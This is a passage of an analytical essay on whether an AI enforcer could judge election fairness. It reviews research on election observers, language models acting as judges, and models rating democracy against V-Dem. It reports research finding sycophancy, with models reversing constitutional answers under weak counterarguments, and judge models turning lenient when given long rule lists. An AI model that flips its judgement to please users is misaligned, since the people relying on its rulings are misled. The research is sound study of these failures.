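where *q* is the chance that the observers condemn the election, *B* is the benefit of a good report, *C* is the cost of a bad one, and *R* is the cost of refusing to invite them. Suppose *q* is 40%, *B* is 10 and *C* is 20. The left side is 6 − 8 = −2. When refusing costs nothing, the leader keeps observers out. Once refusing costs 5, inviting them is the smaller loss, even though the leader expects to come out worse than if observation had never become normal.

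Observation does make cheating harder. Hyde's evidence includes a natural experiment from Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which President Robert Kocharian sought a second term. The OSCE had assigned its observers to polling stations almost at random, so the stations they visited should have resembled the others. Kocharian's share of the vote was about six percentage points lower at the observed stations in the first round and about two points lower in the second. The most likely explanation is that officials cheated less while foreigners were watching. Kocharian finished just short of a majority in the first round, so the observers may have forced him into the runoff, which he won.

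Because the assignment was not truly random, a hidden difference between the stations could explain part of the gap. The comparison also covers only what happened at polling stations, and a leader can lower *q* by cheating elsewhere.

Armenia's government seems to have done that. The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?* reports that the OSCE condemned the 2003 elections for fraudulent voting and counting. Before the 2007 parliamentary elections, Kocharian's side encouraged biased media coverage and pressed government employees to campaign for it. Pro-government parties won, and observers judged the elections much more favorably.

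The article describes a study in which the political scientists Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno looked for the same pattern in 944 elections between 1990 and 2007. They found that high-quality observation was "robustly associated" with a later decline in the rule of law. They attribute this to leaders who can no longer stuff ballot boxes and so turn to controlling courts, officials and the media. This does more lasting damage than ballot stuffing because a captured court continues to affect the country between elections.

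Observers may also be more likely to go to countries where things are already getting worse, which would produce the same association even if observing did no harm. Simpser and Donno used statistical methods to allow for this, but nobody can randomly assign observers to countries, so Hyde's result is more secure than theirs. Both results are consistent with observers reducing the fraud they can see and some governments then finding methods that are harder to see or to condemn.

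An AI enforcer would create the same incentive. If it reliably caught missing polling-station results but overlooked state advertising, governments would put less effort into manipulating the count and more into state advertising. A checklist that worked well in its first year could become less accurate as governments learned it, so its designers would have to keep testing it against new methods of manipulation. This is also a reason not to attach consequences to the formal items long before the fairness items are ready.

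### Observers who can be relied on to approve

A leader can also lower the risk of condemnation by inviting different observers. Critics call groups that reliably endorse flawed elections "zombie monitors". These groups may hold press conferences, visit polling stations and publish statements, but their missions follow little or no serious method.

In *Zombies Ahead* (2024), Bush, Cottiero and Prather studied which groups attended elections between 2000 and 2020. The number of organisations doing high-quality observation levelled off, while the number of low-quality ones kept growing. Low-quality groups were more likely to appear in countries that had close ties to Russia or belonged to regional organisations run by authoritarian states.

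Classifying a group as low-quality takes some judgement, and a researcher who did so simply because they disliked its conclusions would be arguing in a circle. One way to avoid this is to check whether the group publishes its work. The *Supporting Information for "Zombies Ahead"* includes an alternative coding based on groups with more than two-thirds of their reports missing. An enforcer could adopt this easily checked standard by giving no weight to observers who do not publish their methods and findings. Item 7 on the formal checklist requires only that a government admit observers, so a government could pass it by inviting only friendly ones.

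*Blaming the Refs*, a draft paper, distinguishes two ways governments respond to critical observers. They can attack the observers' competence or motives, as Venezuela's foreign minister did after the UN panel's report, or they can bring in a second group that approves of the election. The second group does not have to persuade everyone. Most citizens cannot compare the methods of two foreign missions, so a dispute may be enough to make the criticism look like one opinion among several.

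A government could answer an AI enforcer in the same way. For little money, it could run another AI system with a more lenient checklist and announce that the system had certified the election. To compete, the original enforcer would have to publish its evidence in a form that journalists, opposition parties and other governments could check, as the Venezuelan opposition did with its tally sheets.

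## Experiments with language models as judges

An AI enforcer would probably run on a language model such as GPT or Claude. Whether it certified an election like Hungary's in 2022 would depend partly on how closely it kept to the letter of the rules. Legal scholars have begun to measure this by giving models the same cases as human judges. Most of the models followed the letter of the law even when the circumstances favored a different outcome. None of the experiments involved an election dispute, so they offer only indirect evidence of how an enforcer would behave.

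### A war-crimes appeal

The best-known experiment reused a case written for human judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges a simulated appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision, and each judge saw one of the four versions.

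Precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the decision, but the rates at which they upheld it differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o and found the opposite. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. According to Tech.co's *Study*, GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of cases, compared with 85% for law students given the same exercise. Tech.co also writes that a sympathetic defendant swayed the judges 65% of the time, but the experiment could not have produced that figure, because no judge saw both defendants.

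Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o judge more like a human. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, in a separate attempt, told it to consider sympathy. Neither attempt worked. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude wrote and the two scholars lightly edited, explains that the model would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

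They consider this a weakness. They argue that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome, in a passage that the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton and the law professor Nancy Rapoport quote in their published conversation about the study. They add that GPT-4o decided much as students do, and that few people think students make better judges than professionals.

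That argument is incomplete because experienced judges differ from students in many ways, and being more lenient toward a likeable war criminal is not obviously an improvement. It is also hard to appeal a decision based on a consideration that the judge never wrote down.

The missing reasons may help explain the model's behaviour. Posner said in a 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, without access to the motives behind them. If judges write as though precedent decided the case, a model trained on their opinions will learn that precedent decides cases.

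### Rules and standards

The ten formal items are mostly what lawyers call rules, which settle the answer in advance, as a speed limit does. The fairness items are standards, which require someone to weigh the circumstances, as a duty to drive reasonably does.

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, tested whether rules constrain judges more than standards do. They gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. Some judges imagined sitting in Wyoming, where courts apply the law of the place of the accident. Others imagined sitting in South Dakota, where courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experiment also varied which party was more sympathetic.

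In *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (2023), Spamann and Klerman found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges at all, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard. Judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to decide by the older rule. Sympathy had no detectable effect this time, which is a reason to be careful about claiming that it generally sways human judges.

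Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with newer models in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time under both the rule and the standard, while the 61 judges did so about half the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, but some other models did. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

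"Correct" here means what a straightforward reading of the law requires. Posner and Saran accept that a judge who departs from that reading under a standard may be using the discretion the standard allows. Still, GPT-5 applied the standard as correctly as the rule, which matters for the fairness items because a formalist model can evidently weigh circumstances when the law requires it. But this standard was easy to apply, because courts have a familiar list of factors for it and the experimenters supplied the facts. "Equal treatment of contestants" has no such list, and the government may be hiding the facts.

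### Law or justice, on request

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger comparison, with six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. They gave short cases to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and to laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. In these cases, a legal rule conflicted with what seemed just in the circumstances.

People balanced law and justice, whereas the models applied whichever one they were told to. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in their reasoning, and those told to decide by justice disregarded the legal rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference to the models, although both affected people. Telling the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, worked slightly better than it had for Posner and Saran.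 It made the models somewhat less formalist, but they remained far more rigid than people.

One sentence in the instructions could switch the models from applying rules to doing justice, so calling an AI enforcer "formalist" does not mean it is attached to rules as such. An enforcer told to apply Hungarian electoral law would probably have accepted the election commission's dismissals in 2026. One told to do justice might have condemned the commission, but it might also have approved any shortcut Tisza took afterwards to remove Orbán's appointees. Neither would have given some weight to both rules and justice, as Katz and Zamir saw people do.

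The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Consistency is usually good in a judge, but disagreement among judges can show that a question is close, as the nine-to-eight vote in *Merabishvili* did. A model that gives the same answer a hundred times may look certain about a question that would divide a human court.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found the same lack of spread when models and people judged what was reasonable, perhaps the most common standard in law. The models' answers tracked people's fairly well on average, with some exceptions. On a question about detaining immigrants, for example, the models' answers were higher than people's in 94% of paired comparisons. One question is weak evidence, but an AI enforcer would constantly face politically charged questions.

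### When the purpose of a rule is on the page

Other research makes the models look less rigid. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models on cases where a rule's wording and its purpose can conflict. One rule bans dogs from a restaurant to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. The last column below applies the same idea to item 6 on the formal checklist, a lawfully constituted election commission.

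| Case in the restaurant | Wording broken | Purpose defeated | Equivalent election commission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A noisy dog | Yes | Yes | Unlawfully appointed and biased |
| A well-behaved service dog | Yes | No | One irregular appointment, but impartial rulings |
| A squawking parrot | No | Yes | Lawfully appointed and biased, as in Hungary |
| A friend who comes to lunch | No | No | Lawfully appointed and impartial |

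In the first of five experiments, 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, rated whether someone had broken a rule. The rule's wording and its purpose both affected the ratings of people and models. Some of the cases were already online, so the models might have memorised the published results. The researchers therefore wrote new cases after the models' training cutoffs. In these cases, purpose affected the models' ratings almost as much as wording did, by an estimated 2.43 to 3.19 points depending on the model, compared with 2.62 to 3.54 for wording.

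This result is compatible with the formalism findings, although it seems to conflict with them. A rule's purpose is a legal consideration that a lawyer can argue from, whereas the defendant's likeability in the war-crimes appeal was legally irrelevant. The models may be good at ignoring what the law makes irrelevant and still take account of a purpose that someone has written down for them.

If so, a simple way to improve the formal checklist would be to print the purpose beside each item, for example "a lawfully constituted election commission, so that no party controls the rulings". Hungary's commission would then meet the item's wording but fail its stated purpose. Nobody has tested whether models would treat the commission as they treated the parrot, and a dispute about a country's government involves far more conflicting evidence than a dispute about a pet.

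### Newer models on real cases

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models might have become less formalist. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, provide some evidence from real criminal cases. For each case, lawyers wrote out the court's actual judgment and two bad alternatives. One applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and the other argued from the story on unsupported legal grounds. The researchers then checked which of the three each model's sentence and outcome came closest to, in 128 cases:

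| Model | The court's judgment | Rigid application | Unsupported grounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

The four commercial models usually agreed with the court, and when they didn't, they tended to be too rigid. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, made many more mistakes, mostly in the other direction. The commercial models made too few mistakes to be ranked by rigidity.

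On this evidence, rigidity is a smaller problem than the earlier experiments suggest, at least when the file describes the circumstances and includes comparable precedents. But the test treats the court's decision as the right answer. In a country where the government influences the courts, a model that predicted their decisions perfectly would reproduce their bias and would, for example, have sentenced Demirtaş.

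*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a related tendency for models to change many of their decisions when given a description of how to read the law. The researchers asked ten recent models to decide 110 cases on which the US Supreme Court had split. Without further guidance, the models sided with the majority 91% of the time, though some of this agreement may come from memory, since the decisions are public. The researchers then gave the models a profile of an unnamed judge's legal philosophy and asked how that judge would decide. When the judge had dissented, the models gave the dissenters' answer 41% of the time, up from 9%.

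### The person who frames the question

American lawyers disagree about whether to read the constitution according to its original meaning, and about how much room judges should leave for moral judgement. Coan and Surden argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* that anyone who asks a model what the constitution requires must therefore either choose a method of interpretation or leave the choice to the model. The wording of the question can also favour one side.

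Coan and Surden gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the questions from two Supreme Court cases, one on abortion and one on affirmative action. The two models mostly agreed with each other, but their answers depended heavily on the prompt. Both reversed their answers in every case when given counterarguments that "any first-year law student could formulate". Coan and Surden attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to adjust their answers to please the user.

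They derive from this a "law of conservation of judgment", under which value judgements can move from the judge to the person who writes the prompt or the company that trains the model, but do not disappear. They do not conclude that human judges are better, since people have plenty of faults too.

Venezuela's ban on María Corina Machado shows how much the choice of question can matter. "Does the comptroller law allow officials to disqualify a candidate?" invites a yes, while "Can anyone lose their political rights without a final court judgment?" invites a no, because the constitution requires such a judgment. Both are fair questions about the ban, so a government that could choose which one to ask could largely determine the answer.

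The instability may have shrunk since those 2024 models. Nunes and colleagues found that models' sensitivity to wording and purpose persisted when the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, was changed. But *Prompting from the bench* (2025) cites evidence that models' readings of legal terms shift with the phrasing of the question. The cases in the two papers differ too much to settle whether the instability has shrunk. An enforcer could at least publish fixed questions before the campaign and let both sides submit arguments. Its designers could also check how often a bad argument changes its decision.

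Even when the question is fixed, the answer can depend on the model. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared five models applying 56 rules. Most leaned towards broad readings, but this varied from rule to rule, and on many rules the models disagreed about whether someone had complied. If a law forbids state bodies to campaign, a broad reading would cover Orbán's letters to voters on official letterhead, but a narrow one might not. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) object to the idea that a model could settle such a question by reporting a word's ordinary meaning. Deciding what counts as "campaigning" for a legal purpose partly means deciding what the law should forbid.

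### Thirteen questions at once

A more practical problem is how an enforcer goes through its list of rules. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 conversations between a user and an AI system, and 57 rules on how an AI system should behave. They asked the models about each rule separately, then about the whole list at once. The two methods should agree, because breaking any one rule should count as breaking the list.

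The models often judged a conversation differently when they saw the whole list of rules than when they saw one rule at a time, and they were almost always more lenient with the whole list. In one conversation, an AI system told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all 57. The two methods disagreed in roughly 10 to 30% of the conversations with lists of only two rules, and in 40 to 80% with all 57.

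Making the models go through the list rule by rule in a single answer helped three of them and made two worse. Their overall verdicts were consistent with the answers they had just given on each rule, but those answers were already lenient.

These were rules for AI systems, and an election checklist is shorter. But if the same thing happens with 13 items, an enforcer that reads the whole list at once will be more likely to certify an unfair election. Asking each question separately should reduce that risk, but it would also lead the enforcer to condemn more fair elections. Suppose each of the 13 questions has a 2% chance of producing a mistaken violation, independently of the others. A perfectly fair election would then fail at least one item 23% of the time (1 − 0.98¹³). The enforcer would need to recheck every failure before the government faced any consequences.

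### Formalism as protection from partisanship

There is a good case for formalism, although it has looked like a defect so far, because biased officials abuse discretion. An official who may weigh the circumstances can nearly always find some that favour the party they want to help. Hungary's election commission, for example, gave legal reasons for its one-sided rulings.

An enforcer that ignores sympathy would treat an unpopular incumbent and an admired opposition leader alike. The parties could predict its ruling, and the loser could check it against the text. Judge Norton describes a similar discipline. "I will hold my nose and do it," she says of decisions that the law compels but that will set a bad precedent.

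The protection is limited because applying the rules evenly still helps the governing party if that party wrote them. Hungary's parliament abolished the limit on campaign spending for everyone, but Fidesz had far more public money to spend.

A model that ignores sympathy in one appeal isn't necessarily neutral. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models as judges and found severe unfairness in all of them. The closest thing to a test of partisanship is *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), which asked models how they would have voted in 1,749 US Supreme Court cases. Most models agreed about equally often with judges appointed by Democratic and Republican presidents. This is mildly reassuring, but many of the cases were unanimous or nearly so, and in those a model that agrees with one side also agrees with the other.

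### From sympathy to systematic abuse

The war-crimes appeal does not show that a language model would overlook an unfair campaign. Spamann and Klöhn chose facts about the defendant that were legally irrelevant, so GPT-4o followed the law by ignoring them. But under a standard of equal treatment, or the Strasbourg court's test for hidden purposes, evidence that prosecutors charge only the opposition's offenders is the main thing the judge has to consider.

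A formalist model given only the ten formal items would probably set that evidence aside, as GPT-4o did with sympathy, because no item covers it. With the fairness items added, the same model might weigh it carefully. GPT-5's results with the choice-of-law standard and the research on purpose both suggest this. But Katz and Zamir's results suggest that the model might then give the fairness items too much weight and neglect the rest.

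A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could write a complaint about a government's letters to voters and, as in the war-crimes appeal, vary two things: whether the complaining party is likeable, and whether the file shows that the election commission has dismissed nearly every similar complaint from the opposition. A good enforcer should respond only to the second. Running the test with and without the fairness items would show how much of the difference comes from the checklist and how much from the model.

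## Experiments with language models as raters of democracy

An AI enforcer would have to rate how a whole political system works as well as decide single cases. For example, it would have to judge whether a country's media treat opposition parties fairly. Experts already answer such questions every year for most of the world, and researchers have tested language models by asking them the same ones. But political scientists disagree about how far to trust the experts. They are divided over whether to count procedures or judge fairness, which is also the difficulty with the checklist.

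### Counting defeats or asking experts

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks several experts on each country to answer detailed questions about its politics. Its ratings and those of Freedom House showed a modest worldwide decline in democracy in the decade to 2021. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng looked for the same decline in things that anyone can count, and mostly did not find it:

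| Countable measure | Trend |
| --- | --- |
| How often the ruling party loses an election | Rose until about 2000, then no clear pattern |
| Winners' share of votes and seats | Fell, so winners dominated less |
| Opposition parties legal and on the ballot | Improved in the 1990s, then stable |
| Leaders trying to evade term limits | 60 attempts in 234 cases from 2000 to 2018, no clear trend |
| Journalists in jail | Rising since about 2000 |
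| Journalists murdered | Falling since about 2008 |

Little and Meng combined twelve such measures, leaving out the two on journalists, into an index that was near its record high in 2020.

They offer two explanations for the gap. Governments may have switched to subtler abuses that experts notice and counts miss. Or the experts may have become harsher. News coverage of democratic decline grew rapidly in the 2010s, and experts who read it may have started to see decline in their own countries. If *S* is the published score, *D* the true level of democracy and *b* a bias that all the experts share, then

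*change in S = change in D + change in b*

Suppose a country's true level stays at 0.60 while alarming news makes every expert mark it 0.04 lower. The published score falls to 0.56. V-Dem's statistical model can correct for one unusually harsh expert by comparing that person with the others, so it cannot correct for all of them becoming harsher together.

Little and Meng think bias explains at least part of the gap. They argue that if leaders had become better at subtle abuse, incumbents would be winning more often and by larger margins, which is not happening. They accept that some individual countries have declined, and name Hungary and Venezuela as examples.

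### The reply from V-Dem

Ten scholars, several of them leaders of V-Dem, answered in the same journal with *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024). They argue that elected leaders now weaken democracy mostly by concentrating power and pressuring the press, the courts and civil society. A count of parties and election results misses most of this.

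They also looked for signs of growing pessimism among V-Dem's experts. General pessimism would lower the scores of most countries on most indicators, but between 2012 and 2022 only 32 countries declined clearly on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, while 11 improved and more than 100 showed no significant change. Scores for freedom of expression, censorship and the repression of civil society were among those that fell most often, while scores for vote buying and the capacity of election authorities were among the least likely to get worse. Experts can also revise their scores for earlier years, but fewer than 1.4% had done so since 2019 on any of the indicators checked, and the revisions did not tend to be more pessimistic.

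The uneven pattern is fairly good evidence against general gloom among the experts, and it is also what we would expect to see if competitive authoritarianism were spreading. The revisions are weaker evidence, because an expert whose standards have tightened may score the new year more harshly without changing the scores for earlier years.

Knutsen and colleagues also criticize the scores the countable index gives particular countries. China scored a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. The index had data on only four of its measures for China, and all four were easy to satisfy. One was whether the constitution contained term limits, so the score dropped to 0.75 when Xi Jinping removed them. Turkey got its highest score, 0.95, in 1980, the year the army seized power.

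Little and Meng, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), replied that they had built the index to summarise world trends and had warned against using it to score single countries. They pointed out that none of their critics disputed the flat trend in electoral competition, and that no test had yet looked for the shared, changing bias they proposed. They also quoted Levitsky and Way's complaint that nobody can replicate the experts' scores: "We must accept them on faith." (Helle made much the same complaint about Levitsky and Way's own scores.)

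*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* used countable facts to predict the scores experts would give. It found no change in the average level of democracy, or at most a modest decline.

### The checklist problem in numbers

Little and Meng's index is close to an average of the items on a formal checklist, including adult suffrage, legal opposition parties, a choice on the ballot and whether the government has suspended elections. China's perfect score is a false certification. It has the same cause as Hungary's ten passes, which is that the measures record whether an institution exists, and a government can keep an institution while removing its effect.

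Little and Meng's defence does not help an enforcer, which rules on one country at a time. A constant error does little harm to a world trend, because it affects the first and last years equally, but it badly distorts a ruling on China.

Each side thinks the other's measure may have become less accurate over time. Little and Meng suspect that experts' standards have tightened. If so, an enforcer that relied on experts could condemn in 2025 what it had accepted in 2015. Knutsen and colleagues suspect that governments have learned to avoid whatever is easy to count, in which case an enforcer that relied on counting would certify more unfair elections as governments adapted.

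Counts have an advantage over expert ratings, though, because a government that disputes a count can repeat it instead of having to find another expert. Even counts need some judgement. Knutsen and colleagues note that when two people coded the same elections for one of the datasets behind the index, they agreed 83% of the time on average.

Little and Meng ask why, if leaders are tilting elections in their favour, they are not staying in power longer. It is a good question, and their critics have not fully answered it. Little and Meng suggest that leaders may not be trying harder than before, or that their attempts may provoke voters into removing them. Fidesz fits both sides of the argument. It won three more elections after changing the rules and then lost heavily in 2026, and a count of defeats would have shown nothing unusual in either period. The claim that democracy has declined in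 ways that only judgement can detect is plausible, and the uneven pattern in V-Dem's scores supports it, but nobody has shown how much of the decline in the ratings is real.

### GPT-4o and Llama rate 171 countries

A language model looks promising for settling this dispute because it can judge things that nobody can count, and one model can apply the same standard to every country. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* by giving V-Dem's questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o and to Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta.

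The researchers chose 53 indicators that depend on expert judgement and asked about each one for 171 countries in 2023, a total of 9,063 questions. The models received V-Dem's wording, the possible answers and the name of the country, but no documents. One question was whether the media were biased against opposition parties or candidates, with answers from 0, if they cover only the official party, to 4, if they cover all newsworthy parties more or less impartially. The exercise cost less than €150, compared with perhaps tens of thousands of euros for human experts.

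For each country, Weidmann and colleagues calculated the correlation between a model's answers and V-Dem's. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama. Because the calculation compares different indicators within one country, it shows how well a model distinguishes that country's strong points from its weak ones. This is useful for spotting competitive authoritarian regimes, which do well on some indicators and badly on others.

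A correlation doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low. If the experts give a country 1, 2 and 3 on three indicators and a model gives 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is perfect, but every score is one point too high. GPT-4o's scores were 0.28 points lower than V-Dem's on average, and Llama's were 0.50 points higher. GPT-4o scored roughly 80% of the countries too low, and Llama scored about 97% of them too high.

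Biases of this size would matter a great deal to an enforcer with a pass mark. Suppose a country needs an average of 2.5 to pass:

| | V-Dem's experts | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A somewhat unfair system | 2.30, fail | 2.02, fail | 2.80, pass |
| A somewhat fair system | 2.60, pass | 2.32, fail | 3.10, pass |

With its average bias, Llama would falsely certify the first country and GPT-4o would falsely condemn the second. (This treats the experts as correct, which is exactly what Little and Meng doubt. Weidmann and colleagues call the gaps "differences" instead of errors for the same reason.)

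Both models matched V-Dem almost perfectly for countries on which the experts agreed. The gaps grew as the experts disagreed more, with GPT-4o's ratings becoming more pessimistic and Llama's more optimistic. In an earlier draft by Weidmann and colleagues, which used 54 indicators, the experts' scores typically differed from their average by about 0.25 points for Denmark and Switzerland and by about 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya. Disagreement was greater for poorer and less democratic countries, so the models were more reliable for richer and more democratic ones, where an enforcer would have less to do.

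Weidmann and colleagues looked more closely at El Salvador and Niger, two countries where the models did badly, and found no sign that the models were more reliable on facts that are easy to observe, such as whether the government has banned a party. GPT-4o's ratings of Niger were too pessimistic on both easy and difficult indicators. Two countries and eight indicators are weak evidence, but even the simple items on a checklist may need documents, since a model's general impression of a country can affect its answers.

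Averaging the two models' scores reduced the gap with V-Dem's scores to about 0.1 points, including for the difficult countries. This worked because one model happened to be too harsh and the other too lenient. Two lenient models would have produced a lenient average. Choosing models whose biases offset each other requires first measuring those biases against human ratings.

### Newer models and the scores that changed

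In October 2026, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated the experiment with three newer models. GPT-6 Luna is a low-cost model from OpenAI, and Qwen3.8-27B is an open-weight Chinese one. JEV, from the company TypeSafe, writes no text and instead gives a probability for each permitted answer. The last column covers the 877 scores that V-Dem had changed since the previous year:

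| Model | Correlation with V-Dem | Average difference | Exact matches, all scores | Exact matches, changed scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JEV | 0.68 | −0.16 | 54% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 | −0.09 | 52% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 | −0.17 | 51% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | −0.28 | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 46% | 29% |

The newer models were less biased than the older ones, but GPT-6 Luna's correlation was no better than GPT-4o's, which is 0.63 here because Denney and DiGiuseppe recalculated it. The experiment did not test the best that AI could do in late 2026, because it left out the strongest models, and Luna and Qwen answered without first reasoning step by step.

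Denney and DiGiuseppe also found that averaging the scores of GPT-4o and Llama gave a correlation of 0.64, almost the same as GPT-4o alone. Averaging corrected the level of the scores but did not better distinguish a country's strong points from its weak ones.

All five models did much worse on the scores that had changed. GPT-6 Luna's exact matches dropped from 52% to 38%. Random guessing on a scale of four or five levels would get 20 to 25%. Part of the drop may come from V-Dem, because a score can change when an expert joins or leaves the panel, even if nothing has happened in the country. But the pattern is still a serious problem for enforcement.

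A rater that simply copied last year's V-Dem scores would match the new ones about 90% of the time, because only 877 of the 9,041 scores changed. It would easily beat every model in the table but miss every change. An enforcer's job is to notice changes, such as a government buying up the opposition's newspapers or packing the election commission, so high overall agreement is poor evidence that a model could do it.

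*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) found a similar weakness over much longer periods. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored the power of civil society in twelve countries for each decade. The scores had a correlation of 0.89 with V-Dem's civil-society index for China and 0.87 for France, but the correlations between decade-to-decade changes were lower, at 0.66 and 0.40. Two series that both rise over a century will correlate even if a model misses many of the turning points.

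A model's mistakes would be less of a problem if it gave lower confidence to the answers it was likely to get wrong, because an enforcer could send those questions to people. GPT-6 Luna was overconfident, giving its chosen answers an average probability of 91% but matching V-Dem only 52% of the time. JEV was far better calibrated, with an average gap of about 6 percentage points between its stated confidence and its rate of agreement with V-Dem. Using all of JEV's probabilities to calculate an average score, instead of taking its most likely answer, raised its correlation from 0.68 to 0.75.

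### When the answers are in the training data

V-Dem publishes its scores online, and language models learn from text collected online. A model's ratings may therefore match V-Dem's because its training data included those scores, even if the model cannot rate democracy well on its own.

Weidmann and colleagues used scores released after GPT-4o and Llama had finished training, so the scores could not have been in either model's training data. JEV, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen all came later, and Denney and DiGiuseppe warn that this may make their ratings look more accurate than they are. Songhori interprets the models' agreement with V-Dem as consistency with expert opinion, not as proof of accuracy.

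Even the older models could have read the 2022 scores, about 90% of which were still right a year later. Neither model had simply memorised them, or it would have matched far more than half. But a vague memory that V-Dem rates Denmark highly and Rwanda poorly would still raise the agreement without showing that the model can assess evidence.

This help would not be available for a new abuse. An enforcer might have to rule within days of an election, but V-Dem publishes its ratings for a given year the following year, so the model's training data would not contain the rating. Training data reflecting the country's old reputation could even lead the model to the wrong answer.

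A model trained on expert ratings could also learn their errors. If Little and Meng are right that alarming news has made experts harsher, a model trained on both the news and the ratings may have the same bias. Its agreement with V-Dem would then look like independent confirmation, even though it came partly from that shared bias.

Designers could use one version of a model for many years to keep its standards the same. Unlike a panel of experts' ratings, the model's would not become more pessimistic as the news got worse. But the model would have no information about recent events unless it was given documents. Replacing it with a newer model would update that information but might also change the standards, and the ratings alone would not show which had caused a change. Having both versions rate the same old cases would help, because new events could not explain any difference between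 their ratings.

A more modest use of models might avoid some of these problems. V-Dem's experts do not record the facts behind their scores. In *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Maerz and Weidmann propose that models collect background information with references for each country and indicator, which the experts then verify. This would let outsiders see at least some of the evidence, as critics of expert ratings have asked. The experts would still have to decide what score the evidence justified.

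### The United States as a contested rating

Anyone who rates the United States in 2025 and 2026 has to take a side in an unsettled scholarly debate. In *The Price of American Authoritarianism* (Foreign Affairs, December 2025), Levitsky, Way and the political scientist Daniel Ziblatt claimed that the country had become competitive authoritarian during Donald Trump's second term. They argued that the government was using the state to punish critics and disadvantage its opponents, but that this was reversible because the opposition could still compete and win. Levitsky and Way were less pessimistic in a 2015 article, cited by Little and Meng, in which they complained that scholars were announcing a democratic decline before the data showed one.

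Two prosecutions show why the evidence is hard to classify. In September 2025 Trump publicly urged his attorney general to act against several opponents. Within weeks, federal prosecutors had charged two of them, the former FBI director James Comey and New York's attorney general, Letitia James. A judge dismissed both cases in November because the prosecutor who brought them had been unlawfully appointed. People who accept the new label can cite the president's choice of defendants, while those who reject it can cite the court's decision to stop him. The judge did not decide whether the prosecutions were selective, so an enforcer could not determine the motive from the ruling.

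Perhaps the best-developed argument for American resilience is in *Democracy's Resilience to Populism's Threat* (2024), which the political scientist Kurt Weyland wrote before Trump's second term. Weyland argues that populist leaders destroy democracy only when weak institutions coincide with an unusual opportunity to win overwhelming support. Fujimori had hyperinflation and an insurgency to defeat, and Chávez had an oil windfall. The United States has an old constitution that is very hard to amend, a separately elected Congress and states that run their own elections, and Trump has never had support on that scale. Weyland's argument is a reason to expect that attempts to tilt the playing field would fail more often in the United States than they did in Peru or Venezuela.

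A related objection uses Levitsky and Way's own threshold for an uneven playing field, which requires serious harm to the opposition. Someone could accept every fact in the 2025 essay and still deny that the harm has been serious enough.

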